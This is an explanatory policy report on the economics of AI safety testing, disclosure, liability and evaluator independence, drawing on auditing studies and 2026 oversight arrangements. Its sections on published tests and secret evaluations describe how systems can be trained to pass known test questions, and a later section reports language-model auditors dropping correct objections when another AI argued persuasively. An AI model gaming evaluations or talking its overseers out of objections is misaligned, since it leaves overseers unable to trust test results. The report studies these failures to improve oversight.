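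Unravelling can fail even when disclosure is free and everybody understands what is disclosed. In *Strategic Information Disclosure*, Hotz and Xiao study products with several attributes and customers who value those attributes differently. More information can make these customers more sensitive to price, so even a firm with a good product may prefer not to disclose.

For AI safety, the most serious obstacle is probably that customers may not care about harm to other people. Developers will then volunteer results about reliability more readily than results about danger to outsiders, and people can infer very little from a developer's silence about that danger.

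### The incentive not to find out

So far we have taken as given whether a developer has test results, but in practice developers choose whether to test. Suppose half of all systems have a hidden fault. Customers pay 12 for a system they know has no fault, 8 for one they know has the fault, and 10 if they don't know. A test costs the developer 0.5 and is always right.

If disclosure is voluntary and customers assume that silent developers haven't tested, a good result raises the price by 2 and a bad one doesn't lower it, because the developer can withhold it. Testing therefore raises the price by 1 on average, twice what the test costs. Once customers notice that developers are testing, they pay only 8 for a silent developer's system, which makes testing even more attractive.

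If the law requires developers to publish every result and everyone obeys, a tested system sells for 12 or 8, which averages 10. An untested one also sells for 10, because buyers can infer that a silent developer has no results to disclose. The developer gains nothing by testing, so it skips the test and saves the 0.5.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, regards this reduction in testing as an improvement. If a test only reveals a fault earlier than customers would have found it, the test moves money between buyer and seller and wastes 0.5. The developer would still run useful tests under a duty to disclose. If it could repair the fault for 1 and so raise the price from 8 to 12, then half of the time knowing about the fault would be worth 3, and the developer would test under either rule. A workshop summary from Harvard Law School explains that without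 a duty, sellers investigate too much because they can use good news to raise the price and ignore bad news.

This conclusion depends on the price reflecting everything that matters. Suppose the fault also does damage of 6 to outsiders unless somebody knows about it. A test that costs 0.5 then prevents an average of 3 in damage, but the developer bears none of that damage and still won't test under the duty. If disclosure is voluntary, it does test, and anyone who understands why it stays silent after a bad result can infer the fault. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, likewise find that firms learn more about their products' risks when they are free to keep quiet. But a duty to disclose gives consumers more of what firms already know, so either rule can be better for society.

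Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite had made a similar argument about product quality in 1985. When testing is cheap and disclosure is voluntary, a firm can't convincingly claim ignorance, so it tests and publishes the results. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm's claim of ignorance becomes believable, and it may prefer not to test. Their conclusion differs from Dye's because firms in his model don't choose whether to have information.

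A partly enforced duty to disclose can be worse than no duty or a strictly enforced one. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that a seller can escape liability either by disclosing what it knows or by not acquiring the information. In the example, suppose a developer that hides a bad result expects to pay *f* in penalties, and customers assume that silent developers haven't tested. The developer is better off hiding a bad result as long as *f* is below 2, the drop in price it avoids. But the penalty also reduces the average gain from testing to 1 − *f*/2, which is less than the cost of the test once *f* is above 1. A penalty between 1 and 2 therefore stops the developer from testing, even though it is too small to make a developer reveal a bad result.

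Developers also tend to have suspicions before they test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that a duty to disclose no longer gives the best outcome when sellers already know more than buyers before investigating. Suppose that half of developers privately put the chance of a fault at 20% and the other half at 80%. Under the duty, the confident half test because their tested systems will sell for 11.2 on average. Customers infer that untested systems come from the suspicious half and pay only 8.8 for them. A suspicious developer would also get 8.8 on average after a test, so it has no reason to pay for one, and the systems that most need testing go untested.

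A duty to test as well as disclose removes the option of staying ignorant. The developer pays the 0.5 and everyone learns the result, whatever the developer suspected. But the duty also brings back the inspection game, because a supervisor has to find out whether the developer tested properly.

Legal liability can also change the incentive. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result as before when firms pay for harm only if they were negligent. If firms must pay for all harm regardless of fault, mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent, because consumers can expect compensation whatever happens and information about risk no longer matters to them. This result is less reassuring for AI, where the worst harms could exceed what any developer can pay and victims may struggle to show which system was responsible.

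### Testing with and without liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study testing and liability together in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a developer first chooses how novel to make its system. More novel systems are more useful, but their effects on the rest of society are harder to predict. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or try it on a very small group first, which reveals the harm exactly. It then decides whether to sell the system in a second period. The developer suffers from the harm only as much as any other person does.

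In a simplified example, a system earns the developer 20 and harms ten people equally, including the developer. Society gains from a release only if the harm per person is below 2, but the developer gains as long as its own harm is below 20.

Mandatory testing alone is not enough because a developer can release the system after a bad result. If the test reveals a harm of 5 per person, society loses 50 to gain 20, but the developer loses only 5 and goes ahead. A regulator could refuse approval whenever the harm is above 2 per person, but the developer would still build systems that are too novel because it bears only a tenth of the harm from any approved system.

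Liability makes the developer take into account the harm to the other nine people. If it can pay for all of that harm, liability alone aligns its choices with society's, and no test requirement is necessary. Suppose instead that it can pay no more than the 20 it earns. Once a test has revealed a harm of 5, this cap doesn't change the developer's decision. It would still withdraw the system, because otherwise it would owe all of its revenue and suffer the harm of 5 itself.

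The cap matters a great deal before a test. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of doing harm of 100 per person. The expected harm to society is 100, so the system needs a test. The developer's own expected harm is 10, and it has a 10% chance of paying 20, so its total expected loss is 12. That is less than 20, so it releases the system untested.

| Policy | How novel the system is | Testing before release | Final release |
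|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Mandatory testing only | wrong | right* | wrong |
| Liability up to revenue | wrong | wrong | right |
| Mandatory testing and liability up to revenue | right* | right* | right |
| Unlimited liability | right | right | right |

\* When a test is worthwhile.

The combination in the fourth row comes close to the social optimum because the developer learns from the test what it will owe before it decides. The remaining loss comes from testing systems that were safe enough to release immediately. Guerreiro and colleagues expect this loss to be small, because testing usually takes up little of a system's working life. They also show that society may want more novel systems than an unregulated developer would build, provided somebody tests them and withdraws the bad ones.

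*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the later version, reaches a different conclusion because it lets developers and society disagree about the danger. Suppose the developer sincerely believes the chance of the bad outcome is 1% instead of 10%. Even with unlimited liability, it expects a total loss of only 10 from an untested release, against revenue of 20, so it goes ahead.

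A regulator could correct for this optimism by taxing optimistic developers more. But it would have to know what each developer believed, and every developer would claim to be worried to pay less. A single tax for all developers would be right on average, but too low for the more optimistic developers and too high for the more worried ones.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a policy with two stages. The regulator first allows a full release if uncertainty is low, or limits the system to a test group if uncertainty is high. Everyone sees the test result, and the regulator then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. In their model, this policy achieves the social optimum without anyone needing to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer sells as many licences as the limit allows.

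The limit also determines how much anyone learns. If µ is the number of testers and κ the number that would guarantee an answer, the chance that the test is informative is

π = (µ/κ)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. With κ = 10,000 and α = 1/2, 100 testers give a 10% chance and 2,500 give a 50% chance. A larger group is more likely to reveal the danger, but it also does more harm if the danger is real. If a release can't be reversed, testing through partial release loses its purpose and the regulator can only allow or forbid the system. This seems the right way to think about models that anyone can download and keep.

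The two versions differ on whether approval is enough, partly because the later one takes the system as given. It doesn't address the earlier objection that approval alone leaves developers free to build systems that are too risky. A regulator worried about both problems would want liability as well as approval. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks, disagreement is small and courts can enforce payment.

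Both versions also assume that test results are public and can't be falsified, so a developer that has to test can't hide the result. In practice, though, it can influence the result by influencing the test.

### Should the supervisor publish its tests?

A developer that knows the test questions can train its system to answer them, or take only the shortcuts that the test won't catch. In the running example, a test that catches 90% of shortcuts requires an inspection rate of 67% to deter a developer. If publication lowers the detection rate to 70%, the required inspection rate rises to 86%. If the detection rate falls below 60%, no inspection rate is high enough.

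Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't judge whether a secret test is any good, and a supervisor could give a friendly developer an easy one or leak the questions to it. Secrecy can also make honest developers too cautious. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams studied this problem in bank stress tests, where a regulator uses a model to estimate how much a bank would lose in a crisis. Banks that know the model can buy assets whose risks it underestimates, but banks that don't know it may avoid good investments for fear of failing.

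The regulator can reduce that fear by making a secret test easier to pass. Leitner and Williams find that revealing part of the testing model may still be better, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or a shortage of capital would do only limited damage.

The same choice arises in the running example if a harmless new feature is worth 1.5 to the developer but a secret test wrongly flags 30% of the systems that have it. If the supervisor inspects 67% of the time and the penalty is 10, the expected penalty for adding the feature is 0.67 × 0.3 × 10, or about 2. That is more than the feature is worth, so even a developer that has done all its safety work leaves it out.

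| Test | Cuts detected | Harmless feature flagged | Inspection rate needed | Does the developer add the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and strict | 90% | 30% | 67% | no |
| Secret and easier | 80% | 10% | 86% | yes |
| Published | 70% | never | 86% | yes |
| Published and easily gamed | 50% | never | impossible | yes |

The first row gives the inspection rate for a developer that leaves the feature out. The second includes the extra inspections caused by false alarms. In this example, the published test and the easier secret one need the same number of inspections. The secret test would be better if publication pushed detection below 70%, but the published test would be better if detection fell only a little.

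Partial secrecy is best when a supervisor can explain what counts as a failure without revealing how it looks for one. It could publish the standard and a list of acceptable features but keep the questions secret. If developers could then avoid false alarms without learning to disguise their shortcuts, detection would stay at 90% and an inspection rate of 67% would again be enough. The supervisor would lose this advantage if developers could work out the questions from what it published. It could also let another public body examine the current questions and publish them once it had replaced them, which would give outsiders some way to judge its work, though only after a delay.

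### What a secret test measures

Keeping test questions secret helps only if they measure the right thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, a test organisation, a regulator, funders, media and 51 groups of customers. Developers see how their systems score and decide how to divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. Higher scores attract customers and money, but customers' satisfaction depends on what the systems can really do. Language models make the main decisions in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

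The experiment compared 13 public tests with secret versions. In the runs with language models, secrecy reduced the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction on ten tests and widened it on three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical gap, for example, widened because the secret version moved some of the weight from medical knowledge, which counts for most of the public test, to general reasoning. The simulated developers had become better at reasoning than at knowledge because the tests as a whole rewarded reasoning more, so their clinical scores rose although their systems were no better at medicine.

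When the secret tests weighted each ability as the public ones did, the consistent pattern disappeared. Scores had gone wrong because the secret questions tested something different from the public ones. However, Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves and did not instruct the simulated developers to work out the secret weights and train for them. The result is a good reason to check whether a secret test still measures what its name suggests, but it is weak evidence of how often real secret tests fail to do so.

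The same paper suggests using the simulation to study transparency laws, under which a regulator would force developers to reveal how they divide their research budgets or what their internal evaluations found. The simulation could show whether developers stopped gaming the tests or only presented themselves differently. Dave and colleagues specified this case but did not run it, so their study provides no evidence on whether such laws work.

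### Who gains from an easy test?

Developers have a reason to influence how hard tests are, whether the questions are public or secret. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers on safe development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nine were about safety evaluations. Companies gain from such work because good evaluations can support their safety claims and satisfy regulators. They may also want to design the evaluations themselves, sometimes for harmless reasons, such as fitting them into existing work or using technical details that outsiders don't know. But a company can also gain from a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass.

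Suppose that every developer in the running example faces a test. If the test always catches cut corners, the developer does the safety work and loses 6. If it catches them half the time, the developer cuts corners and loses 5 on average. If it catches them one time in five, the developer cuts corners and loses only 2 on average. The developer would therefore pay up to 4 more for an evaluator that used the weakest test than for one whose test always caught cut corners.

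Delaney and colleagues call paying outside evaluators only a partial solution, because those who design easier tests may get more work. They compare this with financial auditing, where some auditors seem to have been too lenient for the same reason. They recommend that governments and philanthropists support work on evaluations regardless of how much companies do themselves. They don't measure whether evaluations by companies or paid evaluators are easier than others.

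A duty to publish results can strengthen developers' preference for easy tests, because it makes failure more damaging. If readers can't tell an easy test from a hard one, a developer with a safe system gains nothing by choosing the hard one. If an independent body rated the difficulty of each test, developers with safe systems could distinguish themselves by passing hard ones. Customers and regulators could then draw the same conclusion from a developer's choice of an easy test as they would from its silence.

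## What has been observed where inspectors' pay or publication rules changed?

In industries with much longer records than AI, several governments have changed how auditors are paid, or have published more about companies that break safety rules. The best evidence is on pay, from a randomised experiment in India. Auditors who no longer depended on the factories they checked made far fewer false reports, and the dirtiest factories then polluted less. Studies of workplaces and mines suggest that publicity can improve compliance too, but the best-known health benefit of disclosure, from restaurant grades in Los Angeles, now looks doubtful. All three disclosure studies measure how the inspected companies responded, not whether publication made an inspector turn down a lax deal.

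### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

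Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, learned from the regulator, the auditors and the plants that nobody trusted the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant (the most common kind in the study) cost around 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

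The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, a lottery put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
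- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

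The soot and dust readings show that auditors had been reporting false values just under the limit. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range in which a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean.

| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported pollution just below the limit even at some very clean plants, which did not help those plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a plausible number cost less than measuring a low one. Much of the false reporting therefore looks like an agreement to skip the inspection rather than to hide what it found. The plant got a harmless report and the auditor saved the cost of the work.

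Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, because a few plants under the old system were exceptionally dirty. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, since the plants had long records of violations.

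The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were far above it. The regulator's penalties explain which plants cleaned up. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by up to 50%, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold. A plant slightly over the limit probably lost less by getting caught than by complying, so better audits gave it little reason to change, as in the inspection game.

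### Which part of the reform worked?

All the treated plants got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Accuracy pay came a year later. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it began, with no similar jump elsewhere. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but it started for all the treated plants' auditors at the same time, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on the lottery.

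Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor facing re-checks would profit from a reputation for leniency. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant.

The 20% re-check rate resembles the commitment in Maschler's model, since the rate was known and the visits were unpredictable, but it applied to the auditors instead of the plants. The accuracy pay fits the theory less well. Falling from the most accurate group to the least accurate cost an auditor 17,500 rupees per audit, or about $350. A plant that expected to lose its electricity could have offered much more for a false report. Perhaps plants found it hard to bribe an auditor they hadn't chosen, or auditors feared for their licences. Some false reporting continued, so a few plants may still have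 bribed their auditors.

Two years may be too short to tell whether the reform would last, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate a cost of around $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive, partly because the estimate of what plants spent on cutting pollution includes only equipment.

### Press releases about workplace violations

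In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. It sent them to local newspapers and trade publications. When a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, received $73,275 in penalties that April, the local paper ran the story on the day of the press release.

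Companies just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, except that only those above it get the publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to estimate how the publicity affected *other* companies. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so companies could hardly arrange to stay below it. A summary by the Brazilian institute IDP, *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*, gives the sample size as 150,000 inspections.

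After an OSHA press release, other workplaces improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft put the figure at "at least 40" and reported that violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The two estimates are consistent because the 2017 figure was a minimum, but they are far enough apart that the direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of inspections a press release is equivalent to.

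This doesn't contradict the paradox of penalties, which applies only when the supervisor can choose its inspection rate. OSHA and its state counterparts together inspected fewer than 1% of workplaces in 2016, because their budgets allowed no more.

The press releases may also have worked by reminding managers of OSHA. Johnson's draft tests another explanation, that employers feared their workers' reaction. Workplaces improved after a press release in areas with strong unions but not in areas with weak ones. These areas surely differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the condition that somebody must be able to punish the company. Workers can demand higher pay or leave when they learn that their employer is careless about safety. Most of the people whom a dangerous AI system might harm do not work for its developer, so they cannot punish it in these ways.

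### Mine-safety records that were already public

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform of 2010, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could study the effect of making public information more prominent. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, they compared mines belonging to registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports.

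Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes an earlier version of the study that covered 151 registered owners. It reports that citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries by 13%. A conference summary by Christensen and colleagues puts both declines at about 11% and adds suggestive evidence that productivity fell, as one would expect if miners spent more time on safety.

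Investors seem to have noticed the reports. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, another early version of the study, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39% when it disclosed an order about an imminent danger, or about $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion.

The mining results support the assumption that many people miss public information unless it appears where they already look. Repeating information in a second place can then have an effect, although it should have none in the simplest models of disclosure, where readers use everything that is public. For AI, a test result might therefore have more effect in a company's annual report than in a technical appendix, at least if investors expect it to affect profits.

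This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, because anything else that made listed companies more careful than unlisted ones in the same years would look like an effect of the reports. Fewer citations could also mean that inspectors became more lenient, since a company has more reason to talk an inspector out of a citation that its shareholders will read about. But injuries fell too, so leniency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

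### The dispute over restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so the restaurants themselves appeared to have improved.

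The hospital figures mattered because higher scores alone can reflect either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. A restaurant has more to gain from a lenient inspector when its grade is displayed in the window than when its score is only kept on file.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, replicated the hospital result and extended the data from five years to 26. They also collected records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the authorities. The longer record showed the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history, which struck the south of the state, peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from one large egg ranch. Los Angeles introduced its grades while the outbreak was fading.

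Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, but its salmonella rate fell just as far. The table shows reported cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not affected. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other southern counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998, it produced an equally large "effect". They also found a fault in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a comparison and assumed that, outside Los Angeles, these followed the same trend as food poisoning, but these illnesses were rising while food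 poisoning fell.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of southern California is insignificant, and suggest that the grades may have had benefits outside the county.

In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) find it implausible that the benefits of grading spread from Los Angeles across Southern California, a region of more than 55,000 square miles. If they had, the effect should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles. Instead, the estimated effect was the same size across the whole region within the first three months, although Los Angeles inspectors had over 20,000 restaurants to visit once or twice a year. Adding two earlier years of data also shows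 that northern California is an unsuitable comparison.

According to Handan-Nader and Ho, Jin and Leslie concede that results without the faulty assumption are more trustworthy, and that press attention and political pressure at the time make it hard to isolate the effect of the grades.

The critics are more convincing about illness. That doesn't prove that grades are useless, and nobody in this exchange re-examined the findings on inspection scores and customers. But without the hospital result, it is harder to tell whether scores rose because restaurants became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. By the time the correction came, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had adopted restaurant grades since 2003, and Ho and colleagues found that people cited the illness result in 61% of the debates they identified.

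### Language models as auditors

A much smaller experiment, described in Strange Loop Canon's 2026 blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?*, used language models as auditors. In each of 150 cases, one AI system, the actor, defended a decision and another audited it. The cases concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (documents that describe an AI model and its test results). The actor always had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the policy.

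The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions the actor could then respond, and the auditor gave a final verdict. In one case, a model had passed its overall test but done badly for a group of small-business customers. The auditor objected, and the actor conceded the gap but proposed to disclose it and run more tests later.

In 12% of cases, the auditor dropped a correct objection and approved the decision even though the actor had supplied no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation as evidence reduced this to 4%. The auditor never wrongly approved in 25 cases where the actor couldn't respond. If its true error rate there had also been 12%, it would still have had about a 4% chance of making no errors, so the difference is suggestive but far from secure. The post doesn't name the models, and its cases were deliberately borderline,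 so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary audits.

Nobody paid these auditors or offered them a job. The result resembles the sympathy in Ayres and Braithwaite's model, where a company wins over its supervisor with well-prepared submissions. The post therefore proposes that an auditor that has called a requirement unsupported be allowed to approve only after receiving evidence for it or explaining why the requirement no longer applies. According to the post, this rule could also block a sound argument that reinterprets old evidence.

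The experiment provides evidence about using language models as auditors, but little about human institutions. A model has no career to protect and no colleagues who will remember what it did. Its training data also includes a lot of writing about conflicts of interest, possibly including the Gujarat experiment, so behaviour that matches a theory may only reflect training on descriptions of that theory. The same problem affects the earlier experiment in which GPT-4o and Mistral Large were given a list of payoffs and played regulators.

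### Few developers, rare harms and unsettled tests

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because the law set numerical limits and a second team could repeat the measurement at the same outlet with the same equipment. AI evaluators have no comparable standard for many dangerous abilities, so two competent teams may disagree simply because one tried harder to get round a safeguard. Under Gujarat's pay formula, a team that found a danger the re-checkers missed would count as inaccurate and earn less. Evaluators would then earn the most by reporting whatever they expected the second team to report. In a safer version, the second team would try to reproduce each danger the first team found, and a danger found only by the second team would be a reason to look more closely at the first team's work.

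The number of auditors and firms also matters. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so a plant had little reason to cultivate a particular auditor. If there were only four qualified AI evaluators, a developer that drew one at random each round would meet the same one again after four rounds on average, soon enough for each to remember and return favours. A small industry also has less to gain from OSHA's kind of publicity, because a press release can reach many workplaces that know little about enforcement, while the few AI developers already follow one another's troubles closely.

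Measuring results is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s. Yet when Ho and colleagues planned a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they found that chance variation in admissions would make even a 20% improvement hard to detect. Suppose that a severe AI accident happens once in ten years on average and that a new rule halves the risk. The chance of a decade without an accident is about 37% without the rule and 61% with it, so ten years without an accident would be only weak evidence that the rule worked. Researchers would have to judge the rule by intermediate measures, such as how often a second team confirms the first team's findings, but those measures require agreed tests, which AI still lacks.

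## How do the oversight arrangements for frontier AI in 2026 fit these models?

The European Union can now demand information from AI developers, test their models and fine them. Most other arrangements in 2026 let the developer decide whether to admit an inspector, or which inspector to admit. Supervisors therefore often depend on the companies they check, which is one of the conditions that make lax deals attractive. No public evidence so far shows that any supervisor has made such a deal.

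### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose AI models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers must also report incidents to the EU immediately (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

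The EU moved first by writing the duties and penalties into law, but it did not commit itself to an inspection rate. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can request documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, it may evaluate the model itself under Article 92, but it does not have to. This arrangement resembles the game without commitment, in which a heavier fine mainly leads the supervisor to inspect less.

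The Office may not have much choice about its inspection rate. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the unit could investigate only one suspected violation in five, the average fine per violation would be at most €120 million, and fines would deter only shortcuts that save less than that. Losing access to the European market could cost a developer far more than the fine, so the power to restrict access may be the stronger deterrent.

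The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but it later emerged that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models attacked other organisations during tests. Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), called this the first enforcement test of the rules.

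Much of what developers tell the Office stays private. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign give the Office their safety frameworks, which describe how they handle catastrophic risks. The Code also requires evaluations by qualified independent outsiders, so the Office doesn't have to rely on the developer's word alone. But the public has seen only that the Office sent requests and roughly what they covered. This discloses a little about the Office's effort, but not how hard it pressed when an answer was poor.

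### Promises that a developer can rewrite

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If one unit in the running example is $10 million, skipping the safety work saves the developer $60 million, so even certain detection would deter it only if a court counted more than 60 separate violations.

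The fine could also discourage clear promises, because a developer that promises nothing specific has little to violate. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions such as pausing development. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company that writes little down would score poorly.

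Anthropic made a clear promise in its framework and later revised it. The May 2025 version committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell short, though it already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without them. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

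In the models' terms, the developer moved first by making a commitment that nobody else could enforce. Suppose that a pause lowers its payoff by 6 when it has a comfortable lead and by 12 when rivals are close behind, and that the damage to its reputation from breaking its word lowers its payoff by 10. It then keeps its promise to pause when its lead is comfortable and breaks it when rivals are close, which is when it is most tempted to release something unsafe.

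Anthropic at least changed the policy publicly, so outsiders could stop relying on the old one. The new promise is arguably also more believable, because it asks the company to pause only when it is well ahead. But rivals can reason the same way, and if every developer follows this rule, nobody will pause in a close race. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

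SB 53 would probably not have prevented the change, because a developer that rewrites its framework before acting does not violate it. A law that fixed what the framework must promise would be harder to evade.

### Government testers who need an invitation

The US and the UK both have public bodies that test advanced models. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were sharing models with both bodies, although no regulation required it. By May 2026 the US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements with those three developers, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Hatheway considers CAISI too close to the industry to be independent, partly because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of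 contact" in government.

The UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers for access, like the supervisor in the earlier calculation. Access worth 0.44 per round was enough to keep that supervisor quiet, even without an explicit deal. The institute has some protection, because a developer that shut out a government's testers after a bad result would attract attention.

The institute publishes findings, but some of what outsiders learn about government tests comes from the developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with both governments' institutes and with private testers. It said it reported their findings in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

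The US government also has a framework for voluntary testing, and in August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would keep the updated version secret. Londoño (2026) objected to the secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. By this account, the public will not learn which companies the framework covers, who the evaluators are, what criteria they use or what they find. Londoño accepts that details useful for a cyberattack should stay secret, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

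Londoño was relying on a press report about an unpublished document, so some of the details may be wrong. If they are right, the tested companies presumably know the criteria and can prepare for them, while the people who might notice a lax test cannot see anything. As Londoño notes, outsiders can suspect favouritism whether the government approves or rejects a model. An honest evaluator cannot prove them wrong.

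The US arrangement may also not be fully voluntary. Londoño mentions that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A developer that expects such treatment has a reason to cooperate with the testers. But without a published rule, it cannot work out in advance how to avoid the penalty, so the threat does less to encourage safety work than a smaller, more predictable one might.

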